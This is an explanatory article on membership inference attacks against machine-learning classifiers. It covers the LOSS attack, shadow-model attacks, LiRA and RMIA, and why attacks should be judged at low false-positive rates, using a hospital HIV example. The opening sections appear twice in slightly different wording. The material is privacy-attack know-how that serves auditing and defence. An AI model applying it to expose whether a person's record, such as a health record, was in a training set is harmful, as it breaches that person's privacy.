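# Membership inference attacks on classifiers: loss-based black-box attacks and the case for measuring them at low false-positive rates

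## What is a membership inference attack, and what is the attacker assumed to know?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record. Researchers call it a member if it was in the training set and a non-member if it was not. Most published attacks target neural networks that classify inputs, and most need only the model's outputs, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

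Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients to predict whether a patient will stay under three days, three to seven days, or longer after admission. The records hold age, sex, routine blood values and the length of the last stay. The hospital puts the model online for other clinics. An employer has an employee's blood results from a company medical and knows that the employee spent five days in hospital last spring, but not why. The model only predicts lengths of stay, but if the employer can work out that the employee's record was in the training set, the employer learns that the employee has HIV, because everyone in the training set does.

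*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) distinguishes this kind of exposure, where the secret is the context that all members share, from exposure of a value inside the record, such as a diagnosis. An attacker who knows everything in the record except the diagnosis could run the attack on copies with different diagnoses to see which version was in the training set.

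Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, attacked diagnostic models trained on a range of medical datasets. For some patients the attacks were almost always right, even where their overall success was close to guessing.

### Confidence and loss

A classifier takes a record and returns a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the employee's record, the hospital's model might return 0.05 for a short stay, 0.92 for a medium one and 0.03 for a long one. The model's confidence on a record is the probability it gives to the record's true class, even if another class gets a higher probability. The employee stayed five days, so the confidence is 0.92. If the employee had gone home after two days, the confidence for the same output would have been 0.05.

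The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, the employee's 0.92 gives 0.08, and 0.2 gives 1.61. The loss is zero only when the model puts all its probability on the true class, and it grows without limit as the confidence falls towards zero. It carries the same information as the confidence but magnifies differences between low confidences.

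Training reduces the loss on the training records. The algorithm computes the loss on a small batch of them, moves every weight in the network a short step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch, usually going through the whole training set many times. This directly lowers the loss on members. The loss on any other record falls only as far as the patterns in the training data also hold for that record. Any sufficiently large network can eventually reach 100% accuracy on its own training set, as Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*; the difficulty is in classifying new records correctly. An unusually low loss is therefore a hint of membership, and most attacks on classifiers use this hint in more or less refined ways.

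### The membership game

To say what it means for an attack to succeed, researchers use a game of the kind that cryptographers use to define security. One player, the challenger, trains the target model. The other is the attacker. In the version that Carlini and colleagues give, a round goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains the target model on it.
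2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, one that was not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands this record, with its true class, to the attacker.
4. The attacker may send inputs to the target model and read the outputs, may draw further records from the population, and then answers "member" or "non-member".
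5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

An attacker who ignores the model wins half the rounds on average. Winning more often requires information from the model, because members and non-members come from the same population and differ only in whether the model was trained on them.

The game measures leaks cleanly, but its problem is slightly different from the employer's. In the game that fits the hospital's model, the non-members are also HIV patients, but the hospital did not use their records. The employer wants to know whether the employee has HIV at all. A healthy employee is a non-member from a different population, and an attack that does well in the game may not label such people correctly. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, call such records out-of-distribution and test their attack on them separately.

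Attacks usually compute a score for the record and compare it with a threshold. The simplest is the LOSS attack, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues published in 2018. It labels a record as a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the employee's record, which has a loss of 0.08, is labeled a member. With a lower threshold, the attack labels fewer records as members, and with a higher one it labels more, so the same attack can give different results at different thresholds. The counts below are invented, for an attacker who has played 2,000 rounds, 1,000 with members and 1,000 with non-members.

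| Label as member if loss is below | Members labelled as members | Non-members labelled as members | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 600 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 60% | 38% |
| 1 | 950 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 | 95% | 85% |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Carlini and colleagues prefer these rates to measures such as precision (the share of "member" labels that are correct) because, unlike precision, they don't depend on the proportion of members among the people tested, which an attacker often does not know.

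Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table gives three points on one such curve. Random guessing labels members and non-members as members at the same rate, so its curve is the diagonal, and a useful attack has a curve above it. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Zarifzadeh and colleagues treat the curve as a lower bound on what the training algorithm leaks, since a weak curve may reflect either a model that leaks little or a poor attack.

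### What the attacker needs

In this game, the attacker receives every feature of the record and its true class. A loss-based attack needs the true class to compute the loss, and it also needs the model's confidence scores. Black-box access means the attacker can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while white-box access means the attacker also has the weights. Black-box access is enough to compute the loss if the model returns probabilities. Some attacks need only the predicted class from the model.

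Many attacks also need fresh records from the population that the training set came from, and some knowledge of the model's architecture, training algorithm and training settings. With these the attacker can train shadow models, which are imitations of the target trained on data the attacker chose. The attacker uses them to estimate what loss to expect on a record when it was in the training set and when it was not. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues works this way. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) of Zarifzadeh and colleagues uses fewer shadow models and also compares the target record with many random ones. A related attack, which they list as Attack-P, makes this comparison on the target model alone and takes less computation because it trains no models.

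| Attack | Full record and true class | Confidence scores | Fresh records from the same population | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attack-P | yes | yes | yes, for comparison | no |
| LiRA | yes | yes | yes, to train shadow models | yes |
| RMIA | yes | yes | yes, for both purposes | yes |

The LOSS attack appears to require almost nothing of the attacker in this table, but it still needs a threshold. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the average loss on the training set, which an outsider cannot compute without having that set. Researchers have tested how much the stronger attacks weaken when the attacker's data or training recipe is only roughly right.

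Jebreel and colleagues doubt that real attackers know this much. They consider an attack contrived if it assumes too much knowledge, and anyone who has the exact blood values the hospital used probably has access to the diagnosis too. They also argue that a training set seldom covers the whole population. Someone else in the population may share everything the attacker knows about the target, so the target can deny being the person in the data.

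As one of these objections gets stronger, the other gets weaker. Few people share the same detailed record, so the more the attacker knows, the weaker the denial becomes. But it also becomes harder to believe that the attacker knows so much and still lacks the one secret fact. The hospital example is plausible only because I assumed that the employer had data from a company medical. Outsiders who know that much but not the secret surely exist, though I wouldn't assume they are common.

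## What is a membership inference attack, and what is the attacker assumed to know?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the data used to train a machine-learning model. The attacker already has the record, which researchers call a member if it was in the training set and a non-member if it was not. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that most published attacks target neural networks that classify inputs, and that most need access only to the model's outputs.

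Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients to predict whether a patient will stay under three days, three to seven days, or longer. The records hold age, sex, routine blood values and the length of the last stay. The hospital puts the model online for other clinics. An employer has an employee's blood results from a company medical and knows that the employee spent five days in hospital last spring, but not why. Although the model predicts only length of stay, an employer who can work out that this record was in the training set learns that the employee has HIV, because everyone in the training set does.

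*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) distinguishes this kind of exposure, where the secret is the context that all members share, from exposure where the secret is a value inside the record. In the second kind, an attacker who knows everything in a record except the diagnosis could try the record with several diagnoses and see which version was in the training set.

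Real medical models have the same weakness, at least for some patients. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, attacked diagnostic models across a range of medical datasets. The attacks were almost always right for certain patients, even where their success rate over all patients was close to chance.

### Confidence and loss

A classifier takes a record and returns one probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the employee's record, the hospital's model might return 0.05 for a short stay, 0.92 for a medium one and 0.03 for a long one. The model's confidence on a record is the probability it gives to the record's true class, which may not be the class the model ranks highest. The employee stayed five days, so the confidence is 0.92. If the employee had gone home after two days, the same output would give a confidence of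 0.05.

The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, the employee's 0.92 gives 0.08, and 0.2 gives 1.61. The loss is zero only when the model puts all its probability on the true class, and it grows without limit as the confidence falls towards zero. It carries the same information as the confidence but magnifies the differences between low confidences.

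The training algorithm takes a small batch of training records, computes the loss on them, and moves every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. It then repeats this with the next batch, usually going through the whole training set many times. This directly lowers the loss on members, while the loss on any other record falls only as far as the patterns in the training data also hold for that record. As Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, any sufficiently large network can eventually reach 100% accuracy on its own training set; the difficulty lies in classifying new records correctly. An unusually low loss is therefore a hint that a record is a member.

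### The membership game

To say what it means for an attack to succeed, researchers use a game of the kind that cryptographers use to define security. One player, the challenger, trains the target model. The other is the attacker. In the version that Carlini and colleagues give, a round goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains the target model on it.
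2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, one that was not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands this record, with its true class, to the attacker.
4. The attacker may send inputs to the target model and read the outputs, may draw further records from the population, and then answers "member" or "non-member".
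5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

Members and non-members come from the same population, so an attacker who ignores the model wins half the rounds on average. An attacker who consistently wins more must be using information from the model.

That is a clean way to measure a leak, but the employer's problem is slightly different. In the game that fits the hospital's model, the non-members are also HIV patients, but ones whose records the hospital did not train on. The employer doesn't know whether the employee has HIV. An employee without HIV is a non-member from a different population, so an attack that does well in the game may not label such people correctly. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, call such records out-of-distribution and test their attack on them separately.

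Attacks usually compute a score for the record and compare it with a threshold. The simplest is the LOSS attack, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues published in 2018. It labels a record as a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the employee's record, at 0.08, counts as a member. Lowering the threshold makes the attack label fewer records as members, so its results depend on the threshold chosen. The counts below are invented, for an attacker who has played 2,000 rounds, 1,000 with members and 1,000 with non-members.

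| Label as member if loss is below | Members labelled as members | Non-members labelled as members | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 600 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 60% | 38% |
| 1 | 950 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 | 95% | 85% |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to measures such as precision, the share of "member" labels that are correct, because precision, unlike the two rates, changes with the proportion of members among the people tested, which an attacker often does not know.

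Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table supplies three points on one such curve. Random guessing labels the same share of members and non-members as members, so its curve is the diagonal, and a useful attack has a curve above it. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for an attack that never errs. Zarifzadeh and colleagues treat the curve as a lower bound on what the training algorithm leaks, since a weak curve may mean either that the model is safe or that the attack is weak.

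### What the attacker needs

The game favors the attacker, who receives the complete record and its true class. A loss-based attack needs the true class to determine which of the model's probabilities to use. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access also has the model's weights. Black-box access is enough to compute the loss if the model returns probabilities. Some attacks use only the predicted class from the model's output.

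Many attacks also require fresh records from the population that the training set came from, and some knowledge of how the developer trained the model, such as its architecture and training algorithm. The attacker uses these to train shadow models, which are imitations of the target trained on data the attacker chose. From them, the attacker estimates what loss to expect on a record when it was in the training set and when it was not. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues uses shadow models this way. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) of Zarifzadeh and colleagues needs fewer shadow models and also compares the target record with many random ones. Attack-P, an older method that takes less computation, makes such a comparison using only the target model, without training any others.

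| Attack | Full record and true class | Confidence scores | Fresh records from the same population | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attack-P | yes | yes | yes, for comparison | no |
| LiRA | yes | yes | yes, to train shadow models | yes |
| RMIA | yes | yes | yes, for both purposes | yes |

The LOSS attack requires a threshold, although it appears to need almost nothing in this table. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the average loss on the training set, which an outsider cannot compute without that set. The other three attacks may work less well when the attacker's data or training recipe only roughly matches the target model's.

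Jebreel and colleagues doubt that real attackers know this much. They consider an attack contrived if it requires very specific knowledge about the target. In the hospital example, anyone who has the exact blood values that the hospital used could probably find out the diagnosis more easily than by running the attack. They also argue that a training set seldom covers the whole population. Someone else in the population may share everything the attacker knows about the target, so the target can plausibly deny being the person in the data.

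As one of these objections gets stronger, the other gets weaker. A detailed record matches few people, so the more the attacker knows, the less plausible a denial becomes, and the harder it is to believe that the attacker still lacks the one secret fact. The employer has this mix of knowledge and ignorance only because there happened to be a company medical. Outsiders in the same position surely exist, but they are probably not common.

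### From pooled DNA to classifiers

Membership inference is older than its use on neural networks. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) asked whether one can detect a given person's DNA in a mixture from many people. The question mattered to forensic laboratories and to geneticists, whose studies published how common each gene variant was among all participants, partly to protect individuals' privacy.

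Their method uses hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each one a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, a frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1. Homer and colleagues measured the distance between this frequency and the variant's frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, then subtracted the distance between the person's frequency and the mixture's. For example, if the variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the reference population and the person has two copies, the person's presence in a mixture of 100 people raises its expected frequency from 0.500 to 0.505. The person is then 0.500 away from the reference and 0.495 away from the mixture, for a score of 0.005.

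The shift that one person causes at a single position is too small to distinguish from noise. Over 500,000 positions, the noise largely cancels, while the shifts that the person causes are all in the same direction. The test statistic is the average score divided by its standard error. It should be near zero for someone who is absent and clearly positive for someone who is present.

Homer and colleagues identified every contributor to laboratory DNA mixtures of more than 40 people, including those who had supplied well under 1% of the DNA, with no false positives. However, they tested only about forty absent people per mixture and also used them as the reference population, which biases their scores towards absence. In mixtures of two people, the method did produce false positives for close relatives of a contributor. Still, the main conclusion was that publishing only summary statistics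 from a genetic study did not hide who had taken part.

The attacker here needs the target's full genotype and a reference sample from the right population, much as an attacker on a classifier needs the full record and fresh data. Statisticians called these tracing attacks. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues used shadow models to apply the idea to machine-learning models, and the name "membership inference" stuck.

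### Auditors and regulators

Strong assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are realistic when a developer wants to measure how much a model leaks, because the developer has the records, their true classes, the training recipe and usually spare data. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that running a membership inference attack was by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy, and Jebreel and colleagues still describe the attacks as the de facto standard for measuring leakage. Auditors can use ready-made attacks from public libraries such as TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter.

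*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) lists further uses. Researchers run the attacks to assess risk in image generators, language models and federated learning, where many parties train one model without pooling their data. Researchers also use the attacks to check unlearning, the attempt to remove a record's influence from a trained model. If an attack still labels the record as a member, the removal has probably failed. In data extraction, an attacker generates many candidate records and uses membership inference to help identify which are real training data.

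NIST's catalogue lists membership inference as NISTAML.033 under "Privacy Compromises". For models that predict or classify, that category also includes reconstructing the training data, inferring general properties of the training set, and extracting the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues define the attack by the same game between attacker and challenger, and give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. The catalogue is voluntary guidance.

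In Britain, membership inference falls under data protection law. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats it as one of two main privacy attacks on AI models. The other is model inversion, in which the attacker learns new personal details about people in the training data; membership inference need not reveal any. According to the ICO, the seriousness of an attack depends on who is in the training data. Revealing that someone was in a large sample of the general public discloses little, but revealing that they were in a dataset of patients with dementia or HIV may be a serious breach. The ICO's functions passed to a new Information Commission on 30 September 2026, with the regulator's role and powers unchanged, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

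Under the ICO's audit toolkit, organisations have to show how they protect against membership inference. According to *Information security and integrity*, they should have security measures against it and consider whether users need to see confidence information at all.

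## How does a model's loss reveal its training data?

Training lowers the loss on members directly, but how far depends on the record, and a very simple model is enough to show this.

Suppose that instead of using a neural network, the hospital predicted the average stay in its training set for every patient. Four patients averaged ten days and a fifth stayed fifteen. A model trained on the first four predicts ten days for the fifth, an error of five days and a squared-error loss of 25. If the fifth patient joins the training set, the average rises to eleven, the error falls to four days and the loss falls to 16. If the training set had 99 other patients averaging ten days, instead of four other patients, adding the fifteen-day patient would raise the average only to 10.05 and lower the loss only from 25 to 24.5.

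Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of a record's features, behaves the same way. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) starts from the classical identity that the loss on a training record equals (1 − h)² times the loss the model would have had on that record if trained without it. Here h is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the record pulls the model's prediction towards its own value. In the averaging model, the leverage is one divided by the number of records. With five patients, the factor is therefore 0.8² = 0.64, which reduces a loss of 25 to 16.

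For normally distributed data, Dorseuil and colleagues show that the expected drop in a record's loss is roughly 2ε²h̄/(n − p). Here n is the number of records, p is the number of features in each, ε is the distance between the record's outcome and the true underlying relationship, and h̄ grows with how unusual the record's features are. So the drop is large for a patient with odd blood values and a surprising length of stay, and almost zero for an ordinary patient. It shrinks for both as the hospital adds patients.

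Neural networks have no such exact formula, but they can fit individual records very closely. Carlini and colleagues cite an experiment in which standard networks learned a training set with random labels. Random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new records, so the networks must have memorized each training record. On a new record with a random label, they can do no better than chance.

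### The LOSS attack on six records

The LOSS attack from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) compares every record's loss with the same threshold. Here is the attack applied to six invented patients, three of whom were in the hospital's training set. The threshold is 0.23, the average loss of those three.

| Patient | Truth | Confidence | Loss | Attack's answer |
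|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | member | 0.97 | 0.03 | member |
| B | member | 0.95 | 0.05 | member |
| C | member | 0.55 | 0.60 | non-member (wrong) |
| D | non-member | 0.99 | 0.01 | member (wrong) |
| E | non-member | 0.70 | 0.36 | non-member |
| F | non-member | 0.10 | 2.30 | non-member |

The attack identifies two of the three members and wrongly flags one of the three non-members. It misses Patient C, a hard case that the model fits loosely even after training on it. It flags Patient D, who is so typical that the model predicts the stay almost perfectly without having trained on the record. Any threshold that identifies A or B also flags D, so the LOSS attack does badly when false positives must be rare. Later attacks therefore set a threshold for each record.

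Yeom and colleagues point out that developers often publish the average training loss, so an outsider may know this threshold without having the data. They tested the attack on neural networks trained on standard image datasets, namely MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same kind in 100 classes). The attack used one query per record, and the test had equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would give a precision of 50%. The attack found over 99% of the members in each dataset, with a precision of 50.5% on MNIST, 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100.

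### What the loss gap guarantees

Yeom and colleagues also proved an exact link between the average loss gap and the success of one particular attack. If the loss never exceeds a bound B, the attacker queries the model, computes the loss on the record, and answers "member" with probability 1 − loss/B and "non-member" otherwise. A record with zero loss therefore always gets the answer "member", and a record with the maximum loss never does.

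The TPR is the average probability of the answer "member" over members, and the FPR is the same average over non-members:

- TPR = 1 − (average loss on members)/B
- FPR = 1 − (average loss on non-members)/B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the theorem:

- TPR − FPR = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members)/B

For the six patients, the average loss is 0.227 for members and 0.89 for non-members. Cross-entropy loss has no upper bound, so the theorem requires a cap, B. With B = 2.5, the TPR is 0.91 and the FPR is 0.64. The difference, 0.27, is the loss gap of 0.663 divided by 2.5.

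The result is simplest for a loss that is 0 when the model predicts the right class and 1 when it does not. Then B = 1, and the attacker answers "member" exactly when the model is right. The TPR is the model's training accuracy, the FPR is its test accuracy, and the difference between them is the generalization gap. Any classifier that is more accurate on its training set than on new records therefore leaks some membership information to an attacker who knows only the predicted class and the true class. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) concludes that a defense cannot be effective if it leaves the generalization gap open, because this baseline attack still works.

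The theorem fixes only the difference between TPR and FPR, though. If a model has 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, an attacker who answers "member" whenever the model is right has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 90%. The difference is 10 points, but the attacker labels nearly every example a member.

The theorem also doesn't limit how well other attacks can do. Yeom and colleagues showed that a model can leak membership almost completely with hardly any generalization gap, if the training algorithm is malicious. Their algorithm adds a few extra examples for each training record, using a secret key to compute pseudorandom inputs and labels from the record. Anyone who holds the key can recompute these examples for a given record and check whether the model returns the planted labels. With three keys and a large enough network, TPR minus FPR was above 0.9 on all three image collections.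 The maliciously trained models were between 1 and 5 points less accurate than normally trained ones, and the MNIST models had a generalization gap of under 2 points.

Honestly trained models can also leak membership without much overfitting, though for few records. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) found 16 MNIST images out of 20,000 whose membership an attacker could infer with more than 90% precision in 74% of the models. Sixteen images barely affect an average over 20,000, so the average loss gap would not reveal them.

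### Learning the rule from shadow models

The LOSS attack reduces the model's whole output to one number and needs a threshold from somewhere. The earlier attack of Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, has neither limitation, at the price of much more computation. The attacker learns what membership looks like by practicing on models with known training sets:

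1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data and trains a number of shadow models on them, with the same algorithm as the target or through the same commercial service.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the outputs "in". Then the attacker queries it with an equal number of records that it did not train on, and labels those outputs "out".
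3. The attacker sorts the labeled outputs by the true class of the record and trains one small classifier per class, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out".
4. The attacker queries the target model once with the record in question and passes the output to the attack model for the record's true class.

The method relies on similar models behaving similarly when trained on similar data. Shokri and colleagues use a separate attack model for each class because a classifier's outputs look different from class to class. A confidence of 0.8 might be unusually high for one class and unusually low for another. Their attack models also receive the target's probabilities for every class, so they can use how the target spreads probability over the wrong classes.

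Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for CIFAR-10. Against a target model with 15,000 training images, their attack found almost all members, with a median precision of 71% over the ten classes. Jebreel and colleagues take the true-positive rate (TPR) as 99% and derive the false-positive rate (FPR). With equal numbers of members and non-members, precision is TPR/(TPR + FPR), so the FPR is 0.99 × 0.29/0.71, meaning the attack labeled about 40% of non-members as members.

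The target was also a poor classifier. Its test accuracy was 60%, compared with the 99.5% that Jebreel and colleagues give for the best current models. On CIFAR-100 the attack looked much stronger, with 97% precision and an implied FPR of 3%, but that target classified only 20% of new images correctly. Shokri and colleagues acknowledged that both models were heavily overfitted.

They also attacked models built by Google's Prediction API, a cloud service that trained a model on a customer's data without disclosing the model's type. The datasets were census records (Adult), digits, location check-ins, Texas hospital stays and shopping histories, which they grouped into 2 to 100 purchase styles. The last column below is the precision of an attacker who answers "member" whenever the model is right, calculated from the two accuracies using Yeom and colleagues' argument.

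| Dataset (classes) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision, shadow-model attack | Precision, "member" if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2) | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Purchases (2) | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| MNIST (10) | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| Purchases (10) | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Locations (30) | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% | 59.8% |
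| Texas hospital stays (100) | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 56.4% |
| Purchases (100) | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% | 60.3% |

The shadow models added almost nothing to the trivial rule when there were two or ten classes, but a great deal when there were 100 purchase styles. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to remember more about its training data and also gives the attacker more outputs to use.

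The generalization gap did not fully explain how much a model leaked. On the 100 purchase styles, one model from Amazon's competing service had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 50.4%, a wider gap than Google's. Yet the attack's median precision over the classes was lower on the Amazon model, at 84% compared with 94% on Google's. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also affect how much it leaks.

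### Doing the same with less

Much of this machinery turned out to be unnecessary. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, removed it in three steps.

They first replaced the many shadow models with one, and the per-class attack models with a single attack model that receives only the three highest probabilities, in descending order. On CIFAR-100, this simpler attack had 95% precision and 95% recall (another name for the TPR), compared with 95% and 94% for Shokri and colleagues' version, which used 10 shadow models and 100 attack models.

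Next they trained the shadow model on a completely different kind of data. Using one trained on newsgroup posts, they attacked the CIFAR-100 image classifier with 94% precision and 93% recall. The three highest probabilities don't reveal what the classes mean, and for these two datasets the members' probabilities clustered in the same region. The attack failed to transfer between other pairs, such as MNIST and the ten-class shopping histories, where members and non-members formed no clear clusters.

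The last version uses no shadow model. The attacker compares the highest probability in the output with a threshold and does not need the record's true class. To set the threshold, Salem and colleagues fed the target 1,000 random inputs, such as images of random pixels, and treated them as non-members. Setting the threshold so that only 10% of these inputs exceeded it worked well on most datasets, but not on the purchase dataset with ten styles. No fixed probability threshold, such as 50%, worked on every dataset.

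The target models were again weak. Salem and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model had a test accuracy of 22%, 78 points below its training accuracy. On the Adult data, where the gap was 2 points, the attack's precision and recall were both around 50%.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, argued that neural networks were a poor choice for the attack model because a badly tuned one makes the target look safer than it is. They returned to thresholds, but set one per class. The attacker trains a shadow model, collects its confidences on its own members and non-members, and picks the threshold that best separates the two groups in each class. On a model trained on the Texas hospital data, per-class thresholds raised the attack's accuracy to 67.8%, from 64.7% with a single threshold.

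They also proposed a new score to compare with the threshold. Other researchers had considered the entropy of the output, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. But it is equally low when that class is wrong. Song and Mittal's modified entropy takes the true class y into account:

−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ), where the sum runs over the wrong classes.

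In the hospital example, the model returned probabilities of 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03 for the employee. The ordinary entropy is 0.33 whatever the true class is. The modified entropy is 0.01 if the true class is the second and 5.17 if it is the first.

In practice, the new score was more accurate than ordinary entropy but no better than plain confidence. Both were about 67.7% accurate on the Texas model and about 73.7% on a CIFAR-100 model with 83% test accuracy. A neural-network attack from earlier work reached 63.0% and 67.7% on the same two models. Guessing "member" whenever the CIFAR-100 model classified an example correctly was 58.5% accurate, exactly as expected from the 17-point gap between its training and test accuracy, so the confidences contained a good deal more information about membership than the predicted classes.

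Song and Mittal then tried their attacks on MemGuard, a defense that adds noise to a model's probabilities without changing the predicted class. Its developers had reported an attack accuracy of 50.3% on a defended Texas model. Song and Mittal reached 74.2% by checking only whether the model classified each record correctly. The noise could not affect this attack, which worked because the model's accuracy was 48 percentage points higher on its training set than on new records.

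Most of these papers measured attacks by their average performance on equal numbers of members and non-members, and by that measure the attacks differ little when the target model is more accurate. Carlini and colleagues later ran three of them on CIFAR-10 models with a test accuracy of about 90%. The LOSS attack correctly classified 59.4% of examples, Shokri and colleagues' attack 59.6%, and Song and Mittal's 59.5%. Using a separate threshold for each class, which had helped on the Texas data, did not raise this score on the image datasets.

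## Why judge an attack at a low false-positive rate?

The three attacks that Carlini and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 models had almost the same balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers when half the tested records are members. But two attacks can have the same balanced accuracy even if one exposes a few people with certainty and the other reveals almost nothing about anyone.

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attackers. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, since the first attacker's is 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50%. But among a million people, the first attacker learns for certain whether each of 1,000 people was in the training set, while the second attacker's answer about any one person is hardly more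 reliable than a coin toss.

The two attackers also have the same AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, with ties counting as half. If the first attacker is certain about 0.1% of members and gives everyone else the same score, its AUC is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 50.05%. Carlini and colleagues give a figure of about 51%, which is too high, but the correct figure strengthens their case. Despite their equal AUCs, at an FPR of 0.001% the first attacker finds just over 0.1% of members and the second finds about 0.001%, a hundredth as many.

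Balanced accuracy also weights false positives and false negatives equally, which attackers rarely do. In data extraction, an attacker is barely harmed by missing a few real records, but every false positive adds a fake record to the results. Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attack has succeeded if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset, and that a high average score without that reliability should not count as success. They add that many areas of computer security already judge methods at low false-positive rates for similar reasons.

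### The LOSS attack on a good classifier

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a standard image classifier. They trained it on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They used the usual techniques against overfitting, and the model reached 92% test accuracy, 8 points below its training accuracy. The LOSS attack had a balanced accuracy of 60% on this model.

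Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable at identifying members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. At every FPR below 20%, the attack's TPR was no higher than that of random guessing, and at an FPR of 0.1% it was 0%.

The 60% balanced accuracy therefore comes from the attack's performance at high false-positive rates. An attack that labels all members and 80% of non-members as members also has a balanced accuracy of 60%, even though it only rules out a fifth of the non-members. Carlini and colleagues describe the LOSS attack as strong at inferring non-membership but practically useless for inferring membership.

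Attacks should be judged at a low false-positive rate because of how losses vary from record to record. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's losses in the models that had trained on it and those that had not. Images differed both in how high their loss was when they were left out and in how far training on them could lower it. A typical, easy image had a tiny loss in both groups of models. An unusual image that was easy to fit had a high loss when left out and a tiny one when included. Other images kept a fairly high loss even after training.

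The LOSS attack ranks all of these by loss alone. The lowest losses belong mostly to typical, easy images, the counterparts of Patient D in the hospital example, so members and non-members are about equally common there. The highest losses belong almost entirely to non-members, because training has lowered the loss of nearly all members.

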